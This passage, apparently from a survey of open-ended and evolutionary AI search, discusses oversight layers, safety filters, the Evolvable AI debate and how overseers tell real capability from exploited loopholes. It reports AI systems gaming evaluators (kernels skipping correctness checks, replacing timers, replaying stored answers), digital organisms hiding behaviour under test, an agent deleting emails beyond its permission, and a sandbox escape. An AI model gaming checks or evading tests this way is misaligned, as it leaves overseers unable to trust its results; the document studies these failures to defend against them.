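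People are too slow to judge every candidate. At ten seconds each, a million candidates would take one person about 350 eight-hour days. Complex candidates take longer, and people judge them less reliably. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest several layers of oversight, in which cheap automatic monitors screen every candidate and pass worrying ones to more capable or more expensive supervisors. People at the top then see only candidates that the cheapest monitors flag, so they miss any problem those monitors miss.

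### Learning what people consider different

A program can learn from a limited number of human judgements and apply what it learns to every candidate. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), Li Ding, Jenny Zhang and colleagues used this approach to learn the behaviour description, which the designer of a quality diversity search normally writes by hand.

A person sees three candidates and says whether B or C is more like A. A model converts each candidate into a short list of numbers, and training adjusts it to agree with the person's answers. If the person chose B, the error is

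max(0, m + d(A, B) − d(A, C)),

where d is the distance between two candidates' lists and m is a margin. Suppose that m is 0.5 and that the model currently places B at a distance of 2 from A, and C at a distance of 1.5. The error is then 0.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 1. Training reduces it by moving B closer to A and C further away, until C is further from A than B is by at least 0.5. MAP-Elites can then use the learned numbers as the axes of its grid.

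On simulated robot tasks, the learned descriptions worked about as well as hand-made ones and better than descriptions learned without feedback. In these tests, a program used the hand-made description to make the comparisons in place of people, so the results show that the method can recover a known measure from comparisons. The researchers also used human judgements to vary the output of an image generator, and people in a user study preferred the results.

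This control directs the search for variety but does not determine which behaviours are acceptable. As with a hand-made description, a designer would need a separate rule to keep the cells for harmful behaviour empty.

### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

Other methods use a language model to decide which tasks are worth attempting. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used one to address a weakness of *learning progress*, which favours tasks on which an agent's success rate is changing. A search that follows learning progress can spend most of its time on variations of one task, because an agent that can collect one piece of wood can make progress at collecting two, then three, then four.

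OMNI keeps the measure of learning progress but also gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well. The model labels each of the other tasks as interesting or boring to learn next, and the search rarely picks the boring ones. The tests used simulated worlds, including a two-dimensional survival game with many trivial and very difficult tasks added. Agents learned more with OMNI than when the search picked tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

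OMNI chose from tasks that people had defined. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has language models write new ones as computer code, in a loop:

1. A language model looks at related tasks in an archive, including tasks that agents failed, and describes a new one.
2. A language model writes a program that creates the simulated world and checks for success.
3. Another call to a language model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interesting.
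4. An agent trains on the task. The archive stores the task with the outcome, so that later proposals can build on it or try something easier.

Versions of the system without the archive or without the judge of interest produced less varied tasks. In the longest runs, the researchers trained no agents and treated every task as solved. Those runs are evidence that the system can keep inventing tasks, but not that an agent could solve them.

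With a judge of interest, unlike with POET, a designer can change the search's direction by rewriting an instruction in ordinary language. But the judge is still a stand-in for human opinion, and Sheth and colleagues warn that such models may not share human values and may favour artifacts that are novel but uninformative or misleading. Interest is also a poor proxy for safety, since people find explosives and lock-picking interesting. Both experiments measured variety and learning, so they do not show whether a judge would keep harmful tasks out.

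### Safety as a second score

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) makes safety part of selection. It evolves scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model, for example by having one copy draft an answer and another criticise it. The model itself stays the same. The search tests each scaffold on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark, and favours scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on both.

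Suppose scaffold A scores 70 for capability and 60 for safety, B scores 60 and 80, and C scores 55 and 50. C scores lower than A on both measures, so the search drops it. The search keeps A and B because each scores higher than the other on one measure. The designer can then see the results before deciding how much capability a point of safety is worth, whereas adding the scores together would require deciding that in advance.

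When the search rewarded both capability and safety, scores on safety benchmarks rose by 79.4 per cent on average, while capability scores held steady or improved. Rosser and Foerster also ran the search in a "red" mode that rewarded capability together with poor safety, and vulnerable scaffolds emerged as capability rose. Improving capability therefore did not automatically improve safety, which depended on whether the experimenters set the search to reward safety or poor safety.

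An average gain of this kind does not show how much harmful behaviour remains. A scaffold that rose from 50 to 90 out of 100 would have gained 80 per cent and would still fail a tenth of the test. Selecting on a safety test also favours whatever passes it, including ways of exploiting the evaluator. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this problem by giving each belief two separate values, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its actual effect. With repeated testing, deceptive beliefs, which do well on the test but have bad effects, can spread to the whole population. This result comes from a simulation rather than measurements of real models, but it requires only a gap between what the test measures and what it is meant to measure.

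### Finding the good without trying the bad

A safety score also can't prevent harm that happens during evaluation, because the search has to run a candidate to score it. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term *selective discovery* for the problem of finding desirable candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. For example, a designer might want a robot to learn varied movements without trying one that breaks it.

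They propose a benchmark based on an earlier experiment in which MAP-Elites evolved pictures. Each cell of its map stood for a kind of object, such as an animal or tool, and an image-recognition network scored how strongly a picture resembled that object. In the benchmark, the search receives a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones. It has to fill the wanted cells with high-scoring pictures without ever producing a high-scoring picture for a forbidden cell. The designer can control which cells supply parents, and may be able to use how the kinds of object are related. If rifles are forbidden, for example, the search might avoid breeding from pictures of revolvers.

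In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many new ways of moving as possible without trying one that crashes into a wall. Both tests need few resources, and a failure harms nobody. They are easier than the real problem in that the designer already knows what to forbid. The histories of Picbreeder's images suggest a further difficulty. If the route to a wanted picture runs through a forbidden one, no choice of parents will make that route safe.

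In a real search, something has to predict which candidates are dangerous before they run, and even a very good filter will miss some. Suppose that on average one harmful candidate gets past the filter for every 100,000 evaluations. If the misses are independent, the chance of none in n evaluations is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000).

With this filter, the chance of a run with no misses is about 37 per cent after 100,000 evaluations and about 0.005 per cent after a million. The table gives the chance for this filter and two better ones.

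| Evaluations in the run | One miss per 100,000 | One miss per million | One miss per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 37% | 99% |
| 250 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | 8% |

These are realistic lengths for a run. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a system in which a language model evolves programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. The last row is about the length of one POET run.

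The calculation assumes that every evaluation carries the same small risk, whatever happened before. That is optimistic for a search that favours unfamiliar behaviour. The designer will have tested the filter on familiar candidates, so the filter will probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar ones. Harmful candidates may also become more common as the search moves away from the behaviour it started with. If the miss rate rises steadily from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 over the first 100,000 evaluations, the expected number of misses is 5.5 instead of 1, and the chance of having no misses falls from 37 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

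Inheritance also keeps misses from being independent. A harmful candidate that gets through can become a parent, and its offspring will resemble it closely enough to get through as well, so misses cluster. For a given average miss rate, clustering makes a run with no misses more likely, but a run that has one miss is likely to have many. An overseer who finds one should therefore stop the run and check the candidate's relatives before treating it as an isolated accident.

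A simulation can make a failed trial harmless, but the agent may still behave differently in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying this with few resources by using two simulations, a rough one for training and a more accurate one that stands in for reality. With POET, an experimenter could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics program, and see which walkers still cope.

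### Limiting how far and how fast a search moves

A designer can limit how far the search may move from what people already understand, instead of judging each candidate. Sheth and colleagues suggest confining it to a small neighbourhood around behaviours known to be safe. If each newly approved behaviour becomes the centre of a new neighbourhood extending 0.1 units in every direction, 50 approvals can take the search 5 units from its starting point. If the neighbourhood cannot grow, the search must stay close to known behaviour and will probably run out of new things to find.

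They also propose *complexity budgets*, which limit how complicated artifacts may become or how much each may differ from the last. A budget gives reviewers time to understand each step before the next. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly warns that systems may come to improve themselves faster than anyone can assess whether the improvements are safe.

It is hard to choose what to count when limiting change. Limiting how many lines of code may change does not limit the effect of the change, as the battles in Core War showed. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more relevant, but it can only cover behaviour that the tests bring out.

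A designer can also write rules that an agent must never break and have a language model check each plan against them. A rule kept only in an agent's working memory can be lost. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent began to delete emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. A permission enforced by the mail program would not have depended on the agent's working memory.

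### Whether speed, novelty and safety must conflict

Sheth and colleagues generalize these difficulties into a *trilemma* for open-ended AI between speed (how quickly it produces artifacts), novelty (how original the artifacts are) and safety (how well it keeps to constraints and avoids harm). They call the trade-off structural and claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

They offer no proof or experiment, only the example of OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. An audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This is a plausible example of safety work falling behind, but without a slower or less varied registry for comparison, it cannot show that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities, which careless checking would explain equally well.

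As a statement about every system, the claim is too strong. A badly designed search can be slow, repetitive and unsafe at once, and a better design could improve all three. The claim makes more sense for systems that already use the best available methods, and there a simple model supports a weaker version. If people must review every artifact, then

artifacts per day × review time per artifact ≤ total review time per day.

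Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day, and a familiar artifact takes 4 minutes to check while an unfamiliar one takes 40. The search can then safely produce 120 familiar artifacts a day but only 12 unfamiliar ones, so for a fixed standard of safety, more novelty means less speed. A tool that halves checking time would double the safe speed without reducing novelty. The conflict comes from limited review capacity, which people can expand, although a search may outgrow it again.

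Sheth and colleagues recommend that designers state which of the trilemma's three goals they are giving up, and choose it according to the application. Art and games can tolerate more exploration, while drug discovery may need to go more slowly and stay closer to what is known. This advice is sound even if the trilemma is only a common tendency.

They also answer three other views of the risks. One is that groups of agents may develop cooperation by themselves, so that open-ended search finds beneficial arrangements without outside control. They reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long or loosely constrained run. Evidence from Tierra supports their caution, because cheats soon appeared among its cooperative programs.

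*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) treats open-ended search as a tool for safety, suggesting that quality diversity and open-ended evolution could generate varied tests that expose rare but important failures in other systems. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same inventiveness can produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, since a search that invents attacks in a test environment can be useful even if nobody should release what it produces.

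The third view is that constraints on such systems may not work, or may remove what makes them valuable. Sheth and colleagues answer that analyzing the risks early can prevent both harm and excessive regulation later. This addresses the worry about excessive caution, but does not show that the constraints would work.

### Foxes, toads and bees

Ecoffet and colleagues draw evidence about control from people's long experience of trying to shape evolved systems. Breeding has worked well, producing the tame foxes and turning wolves into dogs. Releasing organisms into an ecosystem has often gone badly. The cane toads that Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane became a pest. The aggressive "killer bees" of the Americas came from an attempt to increase honey production.

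Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that evolved creatures can respond very well to later shaping, and that people should be humble about predicting what those creatures will do in a complicated ecology. The cases also differ in how much control people had over selection, which matters for open-ended search. The fox breeders could see the trait they wanted and chose every parent in every generation. The people who released the toads chose only the first animals. After that, the toads bred by themselves, and the environment selected among them regardless of whether they protected sugar cane.

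An ordinary run resembles the fox farm in this respect, because the program selects which agents reproduce and people can switch it off. But its overseer may need to judge a trait that is harder to see than tameness, since an agent that behaves well whenever somebody tests it may give no sign as clear as a fox's bite.

House cats fall between the foxes and the toads. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction, and counts cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised and find their own mates.

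### The evolvable AI paper

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction central to their account of AI risk in *Evolvable AI* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, April 2026). They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems self-copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra.

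They do not think a breeder scenario is safe either. Farmers bred animals for milk, meat or wool, and these traits did not help the animals escape. People will breed AI for cognitive ability, which may reduce the advantage that lets people stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, so it could evolve much faster than animals do. Harm does not require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts' behaviour without any intelligence.

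They also argue that any measure that stops most, but not all, attempts to reproduce selects for whatever can get around it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

This can happen quickly. Suppose that a filter removes 99 per cent of ordinary harmful agents but only half of those with a trait that hides their behaviour, and that the survivors refill the harmful part of the population with exact copies. If one harmful agent in 1,000 has the hiding trait at first, the share rises to about 5 per cent after one round, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The filter would remove about 99 per cent of harmful agents in the first round but only about half in the fourth. In a real run, mutation and competition with harmless agents would change these numbers. None of this requires agents to escape into the wild, so the same pressure can act inside a search that people fully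 control.

Müller and colleagues further argue that control is often spread across several parties. Anyone can copy and modify a published model. A company may select for obedience while platforms that use the model select for engagement and attackers select for offensive ability. The researchers therefore propose controlling replication, tracking model variants as if they were genetic material, and changing the pressures that reward deception. In its summary, their institute says human control over AI reproduction should be centralised and complete.

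### Replies to the paper

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is further away. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that people still set the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting system that Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards an ecosystem. He had made the comparison with domestication earlier, in *The Selfish Machine*, written with Simon Friederich.

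He also disputes that greater ability leads to loss of control. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs have not become any harder to control. This example proves less than he suggests, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no increase in its skill lets it affect the people who run it. But if an agent can write code and use a network, the skills that make it useful could also help it get around a restriction. Whether greater ability makes an agent harder to control therefore depends partly on what the agent can act on, which the designer determines by choosing its environment.

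Boudry argues that decentralised control is still a form of breeding, even when the breeders want different things. Thousands of farmers produced the medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and differences in what people want make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. He concedes that some people will breed AI for harmful purposes, but he attributes that harm to their intentions rather than to blind selection. This distinction helps explain the cause of the harm, but it makes little difference to the people harmed.

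If some systems did escape and reproduce, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. These comparisons suggest that a catastrophe is not inevitable, but they involve attackers that were not designed to improve their own abilities.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even careful breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and testing behaviour is unlikely to reveal rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that such abilities could make uncontrolled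 evolution possible. They want policy to be based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, because experts disagree about the danger.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will probably have to judge such systems from outside, but notes that dog breeders did this for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is a fair reply about ordinary traits, but it doesn't address rare failures, because one dangerous dog cannot do much damage, whereas software can be in many places at once. Boudry also rejects the appeal to precaution, arguing that holding back a technology also does harm. He thinks excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops led to many avoidable deaths and illnesses.

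A reader's comment on that essay described an agent system built on OpenAI models that broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument, which requires escaping agents to leave more descendants than agents that don't escape.

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical difficulty is recognising when a system is getting close to that point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into tests. They would check a system for five properties:

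- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging with another model.
- Something selects among the results, such as a benchmark, popularity or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or similar means.

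Nearly every search in which agents rewrite their own code has the second, third and fourth properties by design, so its operator can withhold only the first and fifth. Rana and Singh propose rules that withhold them, including bans on agents that acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. They would also require sandboxes, records of ancestry, a way to revoke any variant, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these requirements are yes-or-no, and they set no threshold for how much inheritance or variation is too much. An operator could therefore apply them now but could not use them to measure how close a permitted system is to evolving on its own.

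## Telling a new capability from an exploited loophole

An overseer also has to decide whether an unexpectedly high score means that an agent has a new skill or is using a loophole, a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. Some loopholes produce a false score because the evaluator (the code, model or person that scores candidates during a search) records something that did not happen, while others produce an accurate score for something the designer did not want. A result that looks like cheating can also turn out to be sound.

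### Falling creatures and empty lists

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results, includes an example from 1994. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures whose bodies were connected blocks and whose small neural networks moved the joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground in a ten-second trial, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. They did move fast, but only by falling from their starting height, so they could not have kept it up. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

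Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, found that closing one loophole can open another. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and that they fell head first and swung their foot into the air.

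GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, favouring candidates that pass more tests. Its candidates earned false scores in two experiments. In one, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as ordered. In the other, programs were scored by comparing their output with files that held the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to the whole population. Most of those programs had therefore done nothing unusual, and reading their code would not have revealed the fault.

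A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a real capability. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a standard problem in which a program must learn which input signal to pass on. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this. Expecting to find a fault in the scoring, the experimenters ran one on every possible case, and it was right every time. It used the order in which the software evaluated the rules as part of its logic. Most problems have too many possible cases to check this way.

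These accounts show what can happen but not how often, because the organisers asked for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

A result that seems impossible can be valid. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best agent for each kind of behaviour, to evolve walking gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. Each gait was classified by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, and five levels for each of the six legs gave 15,625 cells. One cell required the robot to walk without any foot touching the ground, and the team expected it to stay empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

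The robot met the description exactly, since it walked on its elbows rather than its feet and the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the gait settled. Whether this is a loophole depends on what the designer wanted from the description. Here the designer wanted variety, so that a damaged robot would have many other ways to walk.

The finished map held about 13,000 gaits, each with its speed in simulation. Building one map took 40 million evaluations and about two weeks on one computer. After an injury, the real robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and revises its expectations for similar gaits:

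expected speed = speed in simulation + correction from similar gaits already tried.

The robot chooses the next gait by balancing high expected speed against uncertainty. It stops searching when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed it still expects from any gait in the map. The table compares the median speed after this process with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found with the map (m/s) |
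|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. When Cully and colleagues removed the map and had a similar method adjust the robot's 36 control settings directly, the method found no working gait. This is good evidence that a varied archive helps a robot recover. The recovery depended on the map as a whole rather than on elbow walking in particular. For example, when the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that still worked were among those that had used that leg least.

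The trials on the real robot also protected it from faults in the simulator. If a gait was fast only because of such a fault, the robot would measure a low speed in the trial and lower its predicted speeds for similar gaits.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which trained agents by reinforcement learning with self-play rather than by evolution. In self-play, agents improve by playing against each other. The experiment is still relevant to searches that invent their own tasks, because each team's strategy sets the other team's task. As in coevolution, this kind of competition keeps producing problems that no designer wrote.

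One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents that went too far outside the play area lost 10 points. No reward depended directly on how agents used the boxes or ramps.

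Six strategies appeared in turn.

| Games played, in total | Team | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
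| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last step, but agents then learned to ride boxes, which the paper calls box surfing. An agent could push itself along even when it was not touching the ground, and if it held the box beneath it, the box moved too. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment, along with hiders using boxes as shields while running out of the play area.

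A real robot could climb a ramp, but it could not ride a box by pushing on nothing. Both helped the seekers in the same way, so the reward gave no way to tell them apart. The hiders eventually learned to prevent surfing by locking every box, though teams of one or two often ran out of time to do so. Opponents also have a reason to close a loophole only if it makes them lose points.

The researchers then tested whether the agents had learned anything they could use elsewhere. They reset the last layer of the trained networks and gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared the results with those of networks trained from scratch and networks first trained to seek out rarely visited situations.

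The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the exploring agents and the agents trained from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as the agents trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though shelters had been central to their original game.

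Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had mixed their skills together in a way that made them hard to reuse in further training. If so, the agents had a real but narrow ability to build shelters in the game. The tests do not show that this ability was fake, because an agent can be skilled at one game without being able to apply that skill to another.

### Faster code that skipped the work

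The same problem now arises in searches over computer code. A common test is to speed up kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, and an evolutionary search improves them. The company compared the results with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks it counted as successes, and speed-ups of up to 381 times on individual operations.

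Outsiders who analysed the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels could not confirm the speeds Sakana had claimed. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, describes one way a kernel can pass without doing any work. The evaluator reads the kernel's "output" from reused memory, and if a correct answer is still there, the kernel is marked correct and appears extremely fast.

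Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the true gains nearer 10 to 100 per cent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. The original median gain of 52 per cent was already in that range, which suggests that the faults inflated the extreme results much more than the typical one.

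Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the benchmark with a newer version of Sakana's system. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but fell to 1.49 times when tasks whose design allowed exploits were left out. In some of these faulty tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could be larger than them, so a program that returned only zeros might pass.

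Reinforcement learning has led to similar exploits. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the evaluator timed only the processor's main queue of work, so the trained model put its work in other queues. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a small model often copied the PyTorch version instead of writing a kernel. The paper's explanation is that when a model can't solve a task, only attempts that cheat earn a reward. A stronger model still sped up the easy operations and left the slow ones to PyTorch. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of exploit, including programs that run a kernel but don't use its result.

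*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the same problem. Its checks rejected 589 kernels submitted by AI agents, 14.5 per cent of the total. The most common fault, found in 259 kernels, was calculating at lower precision than the task required and then converting the result back. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, and 67 stored correct answers during the accuracy check and replayed them during the speed test.

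These figures count only what the checks caught. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) corrected the standard of comparison and added hidden tests, then had two language models examine the code that passed. It still confirmed six exploits in that code.

### What each check misses

An overseer can start with checks that only re-test a finished agent, before paying for new runs or many hours of human attention.

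The first is to score the result again with an **independent evaluator**, written separately and kept where the candidate cannot alter it. This would have exposed the deleted answer files and the altered timers. The separation matters even more for self-modifying agents, some of which have produced false reports of their own tests. But a second evaluator that defines success the same way will repeat the first one's mistake, as it would have by scoring Sims's falling creatures as fast.

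The next check is to use **held-out tasks**, which the search has never used. Lange and colleagues ran their evolved kernels on new input sizes. The kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage, but those for a more complicated block of a neural network kept it. Held-out tasks are good at revealing solutions that fit only the original cases, but they miss loopholes that work everywhere. GenProg's empty list, for example, would pass any new sorting test that checked only the order.

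Agents can also evolve to behave differently under test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying during the test. When he made the inputs resemble those of their normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test.

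More tests help if they are independent. An organism that shows the forbidden behaviour with probability q passes k tests with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If q, the chance that an organism misbehaves in any one test, is one half, about one organism in 1,000 passes ten tests. If q is 1 per cent, about 90 per cent pass, so repeating the test is a weak defence against rare misbehaviour. Ofria solved his problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing organisms that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors in the real population.

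Testing evolved solutions in a second simulator with altered physics can reveal those that depend on errors in the first. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this test for POET's walkers in 2020 but did not carry it out. The experimenter would not have to build a robot and a real version of every evolved course, but they warn that a second simulation does not fully represent reality.

The test suits cases like the simulated soft robots in the digital evolution collection. Their simulator took larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Some robots evolved tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps, and the software pushed them back out, which gave them free energy. Smaller steps would have stopped this. Sims's creatures, in contrast, would fall over in any realistic physics.

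A finely tuned honest solution can also fail when conditions change. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that perfectly distinguished two electrical signals, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of that chip. An overseer should therefore compare the drop in a suspect agent's score with the drop for agents whose methods are already understood.

An overseer who suspects a particular loophole can remove it and run the search again. It is best to restart from a state saved before the suspicious behaviour appeared, and to use several random seeds, because a single new run may do badly by chance. If the high scores disappear from all the new runs, the loophole probably caused them. If they return, the new agents may have a real skill or may have found another loophole, as Krcah's did. This check cannot help with a loophole nobody suspects.

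**Human inspection** comes last because people are slow, although watching a few top agents early is often worthwhile. Krcah recognised his second loophole as soon as he looked at the creatures. People can judge whether a result is what the designer wanted, which no automatic check can do unless someone specifies what that is. But they can miss a cause that lies outside the agent, such as the deleted answer files, or one that isn't visible. For example, Thompson's circuit worked less well when he disabled parts of the chip that seemed disconnected.

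Language models can read far more code than people can, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace human reviewers. Lange and colleagues tuned three models to recognise faulty kernels, and the models were 73 to 82 per cent accurate. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, so the best model's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65 to 92 per cent.

Even a few missed exploits can matter a great deal because an evolutionary search favours high scores. Suppose that 40 of 4,000 kernels use a loophole and the checks together catch 95 per cent of them, leaving two. If those two are measured as 50 times faster and the best legitimate kernel is 2.5 times faster, the two exploits will rank highest and the search will produce new kernels from them. Overseers should therefore spend most of their effort checking the highest scores rather than a random sample.

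### From a surprising score to a verdict

Suppose a search reports a kernel that rescales each row of a table of 50 million numbers 150 times faster than the standard kernel, in 0.004 milliseconds instead of 0.6.

A simple calculation already shows that something is wrong. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so any correct kernel has to read 200 million bytes and write 200 million more. If the processor can move 3 trillion bytes a second, this takes at least

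400 million / 3 trillion seconds ≈ 0.13 milliseconds.

The largest possible speed-up is therefore about 4.5 times.

The overseer writes an independent evaluator that fills the output memory with meaningless values before each test. After the new kernel runs, those values are still there. The kernel had done nothing, and the original evaluator had read a correct answer left over from an earlier calculation. The overseer therefore has no reason to try this kernel on other tables or another processor.

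The search may still find something useful, so the overseer makes the original evaluator clear the memory too. Three new runs, restarted from a state saved before the exploit appeared, produce kernels that take 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33 milliseconds. The best is twice as fast as the standard kernel, which is physically possible. The independent evaluator confirms its speed and its answers.

Its answers are always correct on ten tables of other sizes. It is about twice as fast on eight of them but no faster on the two with the longest rows. It is also 1.8 times as fast as the standard kernel on a different model of processor, which here takes the place of a second simulator.

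Finally, a programmer reads the code. The standard kernel reads the table three times and writes it once, moving 800 million bytes. The new kernel keeps each row in a small, fast memory, so it reads the table once and writes it once, moving 400 million. Halving the traffic accounts for the doubled speed. The longest rows do not fit in the fast memory, which explains the two exceptions. The overseer can reject the claimed 150-fold speed-up and accept a twofold one for tables whose rows fit.

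## Running agents that rewrite their own code

POET changed the connection strengths of the neural networks that controlled its walkers. Many newer searches, including AgentBreeder, leave the language model unchanged and change its scaffold, the program that organises calls to the model. An agent that writes code can also rewrite its own scaffold, in which case variation comes from deliberate edits rather than random errors.

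In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are infeasible for realistic software. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the steps towards a workable version. *Evolution through Large Models* (2023) used language models to mutate programs, but those programs did not alter the machinery that mutated them. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine let programs alter that machinery, and it tested changes instead of requiring proof that they would help.

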